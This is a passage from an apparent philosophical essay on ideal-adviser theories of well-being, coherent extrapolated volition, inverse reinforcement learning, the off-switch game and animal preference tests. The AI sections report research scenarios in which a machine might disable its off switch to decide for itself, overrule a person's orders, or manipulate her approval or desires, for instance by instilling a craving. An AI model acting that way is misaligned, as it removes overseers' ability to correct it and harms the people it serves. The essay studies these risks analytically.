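Connie Rosati raises a related problem. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate both fully, an adviser would have to be so adaptable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a person is hard to imagine, but not that he is impossible.

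Sobel has three further worries:

- The adviser's views may change over time, and it is unclear which of them should count. There is also more than one way to idealise somebody. *On the limits of idealized values* lists full information, vivid imagination and a long process of argument among the possibilities, and these might produce different advisers.
- The amnesia process might drive the adviser mad.
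- After living so well, the adviser might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might despair of our own lives after severe brain damage.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses the last two, arguing that they treat an ideal being as though it had human weaknesses. Gwern also objects that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, and that no moral theory could supply one. Stephen Campbell, one of several authors Gwern summarises, suggests the adviser could compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, as we do with ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks the adviser could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Dougherty and colleagues made a similar argument about prison.

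These replies work well if the adviser is trying to find out what is good for a person. They do not help much if a person's good simply *is* whatever the adviser wants, because then nothing would count as an error. A commenter on Gwern's summary suggests that some lives may be impossible to rank, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This suggestion fits the definition better, but if it is right, there may be no answer under the theory to exactly the large choices on which Tom would most like advice.

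### Why should anyone listen to the adviser?

Even if the adviser can compare the lives, Rosati asks why the actual person should care what he wants. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but she may lack that empathy and so be unmoved by his wishes. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

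The objection is weaker where the advice concerns something the person already cares about. If her frankness is driving away friends she wants to keep, her adviser can tell her so, and she has a reason to listen. Rosati herself allows that the adviser can have authority as long as he speaks to the concerns that made us want a better view in the first place. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. On that view, Tom's hope of becoming a more attentive listener would already give him a motive the adviser could appeal to. Norlin suggests limiting the adviser to what the person is capable of knowing. The person would then find it easier to recognise the adviser as herself, but the adviser would know less.

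Don Loeb questions whether the theory can keep both intuitions behind it: that your good depends on what you care about, and that you can be badly wrong about what it is. An adviser who learns a great deal can correct more of your mistakes, but he may also come to care about different things. Loeb also points out that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that limiting the adviser to the science of his day would make a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. Gwern replies that practical limits do not matter for an imagined being. That seems to answer the point about lifetimes, but it does not remove the tension between the two intuitions.

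### Goodwill and reasonable desires

One could reply to Rosati that the adviser cares about the actual person, but Shemmer points out that being fully informed does not guarantee this. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but for John's sake rather than the neighbour's. If an adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for you, we would conclude that he was perverse, not that hard work was good for you. We could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, so defining a person's good by what he wants would be circular. Asking a real doctor to be kind is not circular, because we do not define health as whatever kind doctors want.

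Shemmer proposes that the adviser may want you to have a desire only if it would be rational for you to adopt it once you learned that he wants you to. You, or somebody you have good reason to trust, must at least in principle be able to see the justification. If you are about to drink petrol thinking it is gin, the adviser can justify stopping you, because you want to live. But if you have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, the fact that he loved vanilla does not justify his wanting you to want it.

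The verdict on vanilla seems too strict. Someone who wants to eat things he enjoys has a good reason to trust a version of himself who enjoyed them. Shemmer answers that a desire theory is supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are, so it cannot presuppose them. That is a fair point about defining well-being, but an ordinary adviser can take both for granted.

Shemmer admits that his restriction conflicts with a common intuition. A man in the mood for an action film goes to a good Bond film and has a terrible time, because watching it makes him want something subtler. Most of us would say that a drama would have been better for him. But nothing he could have learnt beforehand would have justified switching to a drama, so the restricted adviser could not have recommended one. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or the intuition.

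If we keep the theory, the more capable mind loses much of its advantage as an adviser about ends. The restricted adviser can still correct Tom's mistakes about facts and means, but he can recommend a new end only if Tom's present desires, or desires Tom has good reason to acquire, already support it.

### What the adviser could tell Tom

Some cases are easy. If Tom's headphones are damaging his hearing, the adviser should tell him, and Tom will be glad to know. The adviser should not replace his songs with quartets tomorrow, because Tom would be bored.

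Five years of ear training is a harder case. If Tom complains that he tires of a favourite song within a week, the adviser can explain that richer music lasts longer, and Tom can see the point. If Tom is content, Shemmer's restriction leaves the adviser with little to say. Without the restriction, the adviser has to weigh a pleasure Tom has never had against one he may no longer be able to feel. Asking other people who have trained their ears would help. If nearly all of them are glad they did and still enjoy simple songs, that is good evidence for the lessons. If they disagree, the adviser's enthusiasm may only be an effect of his own training.

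So the objections from Sobel and Rosati hold mainly where advice would change what a person cares about. The madness worry is weak, and neither objection gives Tom a reason to doubt the warning about his headphones. The circularity objection also holds, but only against using the adviser to define a person's good.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to what a superintelligence should do if its makers could give it any goal. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act on those wishes where they agree.

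In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain why aiming directly at satisfying desires might be dangerous. The easiest way for a very powerful machine to do this might be to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. The paper recommends ideal preference theories as a promising alternative.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person. Fred would agree about the boxes at once, but he might find some wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that a human helper should act only on wishes a friend would readily agree with, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling. An AI might go further, but it should need much stronger evidence to push people towards something than to warn them against something. If our distant future selves would probably treasure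 cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, that may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. This approach is more flexible than Shemmer's restriction, since it lets the AI give some weight to reasons that the person cannot yet follow.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that some of Sobel's objections lose their force here, because the method is meant to help an AI estimate what people value and need not be perfect. The AI could simulate several versions of Tom and let them vote and trade, based on Bostrom's proposal for a parliament of competing views. No version would have to live every life, so they would not need amnesia, but they would also lack the experience to compare all the lives. They might still conclude that the real Tom would be better off dead.

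In a comment on that article, Yudkowsky replies that this last judgement probably comes from the human tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains, and that a good extrapolation would remove this tendency. He also doubts that having lived a life always makes someone the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want an AI to give him some for that reason.

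Yudkowsky sometimes treats extrapolation as more than a way of estimating. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* links the proposal to a theory of what "right" means, on which asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want. Sobel's objections apply again to that theory, because it defines "right" in terms of the idealised self.

The method also suits adults better than infants or animals. Yudkowsky worries that if an AI extrapolated only a six-month-old's own wishes, they might not include growing up into an ordinary human, because that plan is the parents' and not the baby's. He would base the decision on humanity's combined extrapolated wishes instead. On Arbital, he leaves other mammals out of the group whose wishes the AI extrapolates, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and relies on people who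 care about animals to protect them. A fully informed dog would hardly be a dog, so its advice would probably lack the authority that comes from being the same individual.

### When the adviser is somebody else

Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference does not require the adviser to be a version of you. He argues that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest, and that a superintelligence might see past our confusions, so we should leave some of the choice of values to it. But an AI could have better beliefs than ours on most topics and still be worse than we are at judging what five years of ear training would be worth to Tom.

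Several of the objections change when the adviser is a separate AI:

- **Enoch's watch is no longer a problem**, because the AI is trying to discover something that does not depend on its own verdict.
- **Goodwill is a bigger problem.** An imagined future self would probably have some sympathy for you. A separate system might have none unless its makers managed to build it in.
- **Rosati's objection takes a different form.** The AI need not acquire a taste for quartets in order to predict whether Tom would. But Tom can no longer regard its advice as coming from himself, so he has to rely on its record and on whatever he can check.
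- **Sobel's objection could become weaker or stronger.** An AI that can judge lives from the facts need not bias itself by living them. If some lives really do have to be lived, an AI without human feelings may be worse placed than the imagined adviser. Simulating the lives in enough detail might also create beings whose own interests matter.

Checking the AI's conclusions is difficult too. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. But he points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge might therefore veto a real moral improvement, but without a judge the AI might go ahead with a terrible mistake. In his later account on Arbital, he says the plan is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a machine more intelligent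 than humans.

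## Mathematical models of inferring interests and deferring

An AI that advises Tom without being a version of him has to work out what he wants from evidence, much of which is his behavior. Computer scientists and economists have studied how much such evidence can show, and whether a machine that is still unsure what a person wants should act on its best guess or leave the decision to them.

Both kinds of model represent a person's interests as numbers attached to outcomes, which researchers call rewards or utilities. This fits a desire theory of well-being best. A perfectionist could agree that a machine had inferred Tom's rewards without error and still deny that it had learnt what was good for him.

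### Working backwards from actions to goals

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. A model of a driver, for example, contains the places she could be, the turns she could take at each, where each turn leads, and how much she discounts later rewards. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward, computes how someone pursuing it would drive, and adjusts the reward until that driving matches her actual trips.

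The method can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learnt from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. An earlier model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which also inferred preferences from behaviour, correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in a set of trips it had not seen. But drivers are fairly good at getting where they want to go, which makes their goals easier to infer.

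Even when people choose perfectly, many rewards fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. A more troublesome case is a commuter who always walks through the park. She may love the park, or it may just be the quickest way to work.

There is a general recipe for producing such rivals. Take any reward r, assign an arbitrary number h to every state, and define a new reward:

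r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · (average h of the next state) − h(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and β is the discount factor. The person receives a bonus for entering each state and loses it on leaving, so the additions cancel out and the best behaviour stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this ambiguity persists in very general settings, even when the observer assumes that people choose well apart from some randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two rewards produce the same behaviour, no method that uses only that behaviour can tell them apart.

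The ambiguity matters once circumstances change. If a faster road opens, a commuter who loves the park will keep walking through it, while one who only wanted the quickest route will take the road. An assistant that had guessed her reason wrong would have predicted her walks perfectly until that day, and would then recommend the wrong route.

### A goal and its exact opposite

Observing the commuter in more situations would eventually show what she wants, as long as she chooses well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) identify an ambiguity that more observation cannot remove. They split a person into a reward R, which is what she wants, and a "planner" p, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her behaviour and has to infer both.

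Suppose Tom plays his simple songs every evening. The following accounts all fit:

- He loves the songs and chooses well.
- He hates the songs and reliably chooses whatever he hates most. His reward is −R, and his planner is perverse in exactly the way that cancels the minus sign.
- He wants nothing at all, and playing the songs is a reflex.

Both accounts predict the same choice in every possible situation, but the first implies that a helper should buy Tom more songs, and the second that the helper should take them away.

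Preferring the simplest explanation of Tom's behaviour would not tell us what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning (p, R) into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. The account on which Tom wants nothing is among the shortest, since it needs only a description of his behaviour and a reward of zero. They argue that a realistic account has to be longer because it must specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

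The claim that a realistic account must be longer is only a conjecture. The shortest description of what people do might well use goals and plans, just as the shortest description of the planets' movements uses laws of physics. In that case simplicity could rule out the reflex account, but it still could not distinguish R from −R.

### Why more computing power is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows perfectly how the person would behave in every situation. More data or faster processing could at best give a real machine this knowledge, and the problem they describe would remain. They conclude that current methods cannot establish a reasonable reward "no matter how powerful they become". They also try penalising explanations that take a long time to compute, but the reflex account runs as fast as the behaviour itself, so the penalty does not exclude it.

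This result mathematically supports the weakest sceptical claim, that intelligence is not enough by itself. It does not support the claim that outsiders can never know what is good for someone else. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice. This resembles Groll's point that doctors know some things about ends because they are human, not because they studied medicine. A more capable mind could use the same assumptions if its makers built them in, though nobody has written out a full list.

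Asking Tom does not entirely avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and the observer still has to assume that he usually means what he says. This assumption is very modest, and most of us would be happy for a machine to make it.

Observing how a person reasons may also help a mind infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and decides to call. She may want to win the money and be basing her decision on her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his hand is even better because he seems confident. Her call is consistent with both explanations, but observing the steps of her reasoning would show which is true. A mind that could read brains much better than we can would therefore have an advantage in inferring interests, provided it knew what each step represented.

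### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Several added assumptions make inference possible, at the risk of being wrong:

- **People choose better options more often than worse ones.** This excludes −R immediately, and most current methods rely on it. It misleads when mistakes are systematic. Someone who tries to quit smoking and keeps failing will look like someone who likes smoking more than quitting.
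- **The value of one option is known.** In a model of people reading serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers set the value of giving up the story at zero and inferred the rest. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.
- **Wants stay the same when circumstances change.** Observing one person in two sufficiently different environments can then identify her rewards up to a constant, provided she chooses well in both.
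- **Mistakes have a known limit.** Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with several imperfect people and an upper limit on how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. They keep only the rewards that respect every limit. With enough variety among the people, this can come close to the right set of rewards even if nobody chooses nearly perfectly. Some uninformative rewards survive, such as one that values everything equally, and somebody has to supply the limits.

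A person's false beliefs can also mislead an observer about what that person wants. An observer who does not know that Yudkowsky's Fred is wrong about where the diamond is may conclude that he simply likes box A. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that inferred rewards can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the observer has missed. A man who takes the bus every day may prefer the bus or be unable to afford a car.

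*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies a case in which a user's actions alone reveal nothing about whether the user is biased. Even after 800 steps, two standard classifiers and the best possible decision rule were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. An observer who also saw how well the choices turned out could learn more. The paper concludes that a machine in this position has to intervene, for example by changing something and seeing how the user responds.

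A machine may also confuse means with ends. Someone who values money only for what it buys will still prefer having more of it, and a machine could conclude that she wants money for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even slight confusion leads to very bad results. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can learn a person's values from comparisons between options without a substantive theory of what values are, because there are infinitely many comparisons and someone has to decide which to ask about. If that is right, a machine's makers have to take a position on ends even if the machine learns people's values from data.

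### The off-switch game

A machine that remains unsure can let the person decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, which is worth U to the human. The robot does not know U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
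3. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the human knows U and always decides correctly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). If the robot does not wait, the best it can do is act when the average value of U is positive and switch off otherwise. Writing E for an average over everything the robot thinks possible, we get:

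E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. For example, if U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, the average payoff is 2 for acting, 0 for switching off and 6 for waiting.

The inequality can hold even when the robot is cleverer than the human and better at almost everything, because she knows something it does not. But it depends on her deciding correctly. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They attribute this to the toddler's limited reasoning and add that the argument would not apply to an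 adult with a physical disability.

For a human who sometimes errs, they derive a formula for the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option, assuming that the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage = σ² × (how sharply her approval rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

So waiting is most valuable when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions closely match what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

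Making a robot less sure than its evidence warrants makes it less useful, even if it might seem safer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. In their simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence.

### When obedience costs the person something

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare two robots that receive a series of orders from a person. One obeys every order. The other treats each order as evidence of what the person wants and does whatever seems best given that evidence. They prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. The more often she orders something that is bad for her, the more she eventually gains from a robot that sometimes disobeys. But her orders are also poorer evidence in that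 case, so the robot takes longer to learn what she wants.

This assumes that the robot's model of the person includes everything she cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out some of the features she cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

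A sensible order can look like a mistake to a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot compares flats only by size and distance from work, and a woman tells it to rent one that is smaller and farther from work than another. No weighting of size and distance would make this flat the best, so the robot will never follow her order, although she may have chosen the flat because her sister lives next door. A human who designs a bat enclosure without room to fly similarly overlooks something that matters to the bat. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey at first and count how often the orders make sense under its model. If too many do not, it should suspect that the model is wrong and keep obeying.

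Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe another way to mistake a reasonable person for an irrational one. If she cannot rank two options but has to choose, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes she has a ranking will treat the change as an error and may become less willing to defer to her. People may often be unable to rank very different kinds of life.

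### A worked example

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, and −10 otherwise. If the machine asks, the person blocks a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability.

- **Acting** yields 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).
- **Deferring** yields 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Deferring is therefore better when p − e > 2p − 1, or e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is how often the machine would be wrong if it acted, the machine should defer when the person is wrong less often than that.

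| Chance that the action is good (p) | Acting yields | Deferring yields if e = 0.1 | Deferring is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

The machine should defer at p = 0.6 even to someone who is wrong more than a third of the time, but at p = 0.95 only to someone who is wrong less than one time in twenty. Much of the disagreement between Mill and his critics can be described as a disagreement about e and 1 − p. Mill thought that e was low and 1 − p high when the decision concerned the person's own life, but for Cofnas's patients with diabetes, e may be high. Both numbers can also vary between decisions about the same person. A patient may often be wrong about which drug will work but rarely about whether the side effects are worth it.

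Now suppose e is 0.1 and the machine is overconfident, believing p is 0.95 when it is actually 0.7. It calculates that acting yields 9 and deferring yields 8.5, so it acts. At the true value of p, acting yields 4 and deferring yields 6.

Greater ability need not fix this. A better machine that was right 75 per cent of the time but still estimated its accuracy at 95 per cent would also act, and would get 5. The person would be better off with the weaker machine if it estimated its own accuracy correctly, because it would defer and get 6. The result depends on the machine's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right about this person. A machine can be well calibrated about medicine or chess but badly calibrated about her. General ability may help it to learn, but if it always acts without asking, it will never find out when she would have refused. Studies of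 how often surrogates and AI predictors misjudge a patient's choice roughly indicate 1 − p in one setting.

Underrating the person has the same effect as overrating the machine. If the machine knows that p is 0.7 but believes that e is 0.35 when it is really 0.1, it will act and get 4 instead of deferring and getting 6. Begon's worry about mistrust of certain groups applies here, since a low opinion of someone's judgement can seem to justify overruling her.

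The rule also changes when a mistake would do more harm than a success would do good. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, with p at 0.95 and e at 0.1, acting yields 4.5 and deferring yields 8.05. So a machine that is right 19 times out of 20 should still ask before doing something that might cause grave harm.

### What the models leave out

**Changing preferences.** Milli and colleagues assume that the person's preferences stay fixed while the robot learns. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that experience and social interaction constantly reshape human preferences. If ear training would change what Tom enjoys, the modeller has to specify whether U measures his present tastes or his later ones, because data about his behaviour can't settle that.

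**Manipulation.** A machine that can influence the person can change e, or change what she wants. If it described a bad action so attractively that she always approved it, asking her would not protect her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that uncertainty about what someone wants can even give a machine a reason to change it. Suppose a machine could give Tom a craving for something very easy to supply. By his present tastes, his life is worth 10 without the craving and 9.9 with it. But the machine thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the craving would count as what he really wants, in which case his life would be worth 100. The expected value of creating the craving is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.8, which is more than 10, so the machine should create it. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination,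 which most of us would appeal to in objecting.

The off-switch game has a related gap because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

**The worth of choosing for oneself.** In all these models, a good outcome is worth the same whether the person chose it or the machine imposed it. If we add a bonus c for having chosen, deferring is better when e < 1 − p + c/10. With p at 0.95 and c at 1, the limit on e rises from 0.05 to 0.15. This may be adequate if making one's own choices is one of many good things in a life. It does not capture Groll's view that Mr Johnson's doctor had to respect his refusal, however much or little Mr Johnson benefited from making the decision himself.

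## Experiments that let animals choose, and tests of how people read them

In 1965 a British government committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell reported on the welfare of animals in intensive farming, after visiting dozens of farms and taking evidence from vets, farmers and animal charities. It recommended against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages, presumably because the wire looked as though it would hurt the birds' feet. When Hughes and Black let hens choose (*The preference of domestic hens for different types of battery cage floor*, 1973), the hens preferred the fine hexagonal wire to coarse rectangular mesh, possibly because a finer mesh supports the foot at more points.

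The hens were otherwise largely indifferent to the floors on offer, so the committee's advice probably did them little harm. The committee also thought that cages frustrated hens by preventing them from scratching and dustbathing, and later experiments mostly support that. But although its members cared about the hens and were much cleverer than them, they still seem to have got a simple question of comfort wrong.

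Hughes and Black, like the committee, were much more intelligent than hens, but they did better than the committee because they ran a test whose result depended on what the hens chose. The case supports the weakest sceptical claim, that intelligence is not enough by itself. It also counts against the claim that a more capable mind cannot find out what is good for another, at least if comfort underfoot is part of what is good for a hen.

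### Asking hens about cages

Scientists have used preference tests to study animal welfare since the early 1970s. *Preference and Motivation Testing* mentions tests of temperature, lighting, bedding and flooring, and others that measure how strongly animals avoid particular kinds of restraint.

The zoologist Marian Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, applied the method to a much larger dispute. Campaigners said that caged hens suffered, while producers said that the birds were well fed and had probably adapted. Dawkins gave hens continuous access to both a commercial battery cage and a large pen. They showed no preference, which she called "really rather surprising". She suggested that the hens might not have found the two different enough, since both were indoors and the pen differed mainly in being larger and having wood shavings on the floor. When she offered hens a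 choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run, they clearly preferred the run. Hens that had been living outside chose it consistently, and hens from battery cages also preferred it once they had got used to it.

She then asked whether hens cared more about the size of a cage or its floor. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, Dawkins (1978) found that hens preferred a larger cage to a smaller one and grass to wire. When they had to choose between size and grass, they chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, reported that hens would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn round, in order to reach litter (loose material they can scratch in). The obvious complaint about a battery cage is its size, so a sympathetic human might have spent all the available money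 on space rather than flooring.

A later experiment, reported in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987), got a different result. It used operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to do something, such as pecking a key, to get a reward. These hens also preferred large cages and littered floors, but they gave litter a low priority compared with more space.

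The methods may explain some of the conflict. A hen deciding which cage to enter chooses once, while a hen working for a reward can show how much more of it she wants. She might care a great deal about her first few minutes on litter and much less about the next hour. The answer may also depend on the size of the small cage and on the hen. *Choice tests for space in groups of laying hens* (Faure, 1994) found that some groups, or at least some individuals, may prefer a small cage. A farmer asking whether hens care more about space or litter may need to specify how much of each they already have.

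*The Gordon Memorial Lecture* (Nicol, 2023) describes an experiment that tested whether hens choose at random by repeatedly offering individual hens pairs of environments with different arrangements for foraging, perching and nesting. Different hens liked different environments, but each was likely to pick her own favourite at least five times out of six. The most consistent hens also chose fastest. Hens that preferred A to B and B to C chose A over C significantly more often than chance, which suggests that they were comparing all three on the same scale.

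The same lecture reports a test of whether hens care more about a perch's height or its grip. Hens like to roost on perches, which are usually both high up and easy to grip. When they were offered a high grid or a low perch, they chose the grid, so they seem to care much more about height than about wrapping their feet round something. An engineer who designed a comfortable low perch would have missed what mattered more to the hens.

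### Making the animal pay

A hen that chooses grass over wire might hate the wire or hardly mind it. To find out how much an animal wants something, researchers can run a demand test, in which the animal has to work harder for the same reward. It may have to push a heavier door or press a lever more times. Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argues that the effort an animal will make to get something is an index of how it feels about that thing. If the animal keeps working for it as the required effort rises, a pattern economists call inelastic demand, then withholding it is very likely to make the animal suffer.

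Suppose a mink visits a pool 20 times a day when the door weighs half a kilogram. If the weight doubles and the mink still makes 18 visits, its demand is inelastic. If it makes only 5, its demand is elastic, and the pool looks more like a luxury. On a graph of the logarithm of visits against the logarithm of the door's weight, the slope is about −0.15 in the first case and −2 in the second.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, applied this method to another dispute between campaigners and producers. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long and swim and dive for prey. Mink on fur farms lived in wire cages about 90 centimetres long and 40 wide, with a nest box. Opponents of fur farming said the animals were frustrated, while defenders pointed to their excellent health and breeding success.

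*The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, a draft of the paper, sets out the design. Eight male and eight female mink each had an ordinary farm cage with as much food as they wanted, and one-way doors into seven compartments:

- a pool of water 20 centimetres deep
- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre tunnel
- new objects every day, such as packaging and traffic cones
- a second nest, made of hay
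- tennis balls and other toys to chew
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing at all, to show how much the mink would pay just for extra room

The researchers weighted the doors with between 0 and 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight on for a week. The pool ranked first on every measure. The mink did the most total work to reach it, pushed the heaviest doors for it and reduced their visits to it least as the doors got heavier. It also had the largest consumer surplus, an economist's estimate of how much more someone would have been willing to pay for something than they had to.

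The team then blocked 14 of the mink from one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. It rose by 50 per cent when they had no food and by 34 per cent when they had no pool. It did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. Farmers had bred this line of mink in captivity for more than seventy generations, so the results are strong evidence against the view that good health and breeding prove contentment.

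Mason and colleagues concluded that the mink's response to losing the pool was indistinguishable from their response to losing food. But the test included only 14 animals, whose responses varied widely, so it could have missed a real difference. The mink whose cortisol rose most when they lost the pool also tended to become more active, and cortisol helps to fuel activity. Some of the rise may therefore have come from moving about, though a mink that runs around its cage when its pool is closed may well be upset.

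It is harder to tell whether a mink that has never seen a pool is missing anything. Vinke (2008), a review of the research, reports that most mink work hard for a swimming bath but some never use one. It concludes that swimming is probably not an innate need. The water seems to create the desire for it, so taking it away causes short-term stress in mink that have already used it. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* similarly finds that mink consistently place a high value on swimming in demand experiments, but that the research as a whole is mixed.

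On a simple desire theory, a farm that never introduces its mink to water may therefore leave no desire unsatisfied, just as Crisp's monk has no unsatisfied desire to be a cook. A hedonist would say that the pool would still give most mink a lot of pleasure, even if they don't know about it. The demand test can't settle which theory is right, but it does show what most mink want once they have tried swimming, which nobody could have worked out from their health and fertility.

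### When a choice is a poor guide

Even a well-designed preference test can mislead, partly because animals may prefer what is familiar. Dawkins's battery hens, for example, needed time to get used to the run. In 1964, African buffalo captured in Kenya and released into Nairobi National Park kept coming back at nightfall and trying to get into the paddocks. They may have correctly judged that a park with lions was worse than a paddock, or they may just have wanted the place they knew.

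Mill would say that only an animal with experience of both options can judge between them, and experimenters can provide that experience. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* describes a study that let dairy cows move freely between pasture and an indoor barn with high-energy food, so that they knew both well. Twice a day, the researchers also took each cow to a point 48 metres from both the pasture and the barn and let her choose. The cows chose pasture about two-thirds of the time but spent more time indoors overall, and the weather and season made a large difference. The same cows can therefore appear to prefer either pasture or the barn, depending on whether researchers measure their first choice or the hours they spend in each place.

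Choices also depend on how the animal feels at the moment. In 1983 Dawkins made hens choose between food and litter after different periods without food. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* reports that her hens normally chose a littered cage without food over a wire-floored cage with food, but chose the food when they were hungry. The first result therefore doesn't show that hens care more about litter than food.

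Animals may also be short-sighted, although perhaps less than people assume. Nicol reports that hens generally chose to wait six seconds for 22 seconds of access to food rather than two seconds for three seconds of access. She compares this self-control with that of children aged four or five. But the hens had to wait only four more seconds. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a hen could accept a month in a small cage for the sake of a year outdoors, the kind of choice that Rollin thought animals could not make.

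Animals sometimes choose things that harm them. A dog will happily eat chocolate, which is poisonous to it, so we can't judge from its eagerness whether the food is safe. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* notes that animals do not necessarily choose what is best for their health, and that an animal may prefer something but not suffer when deprived of it.

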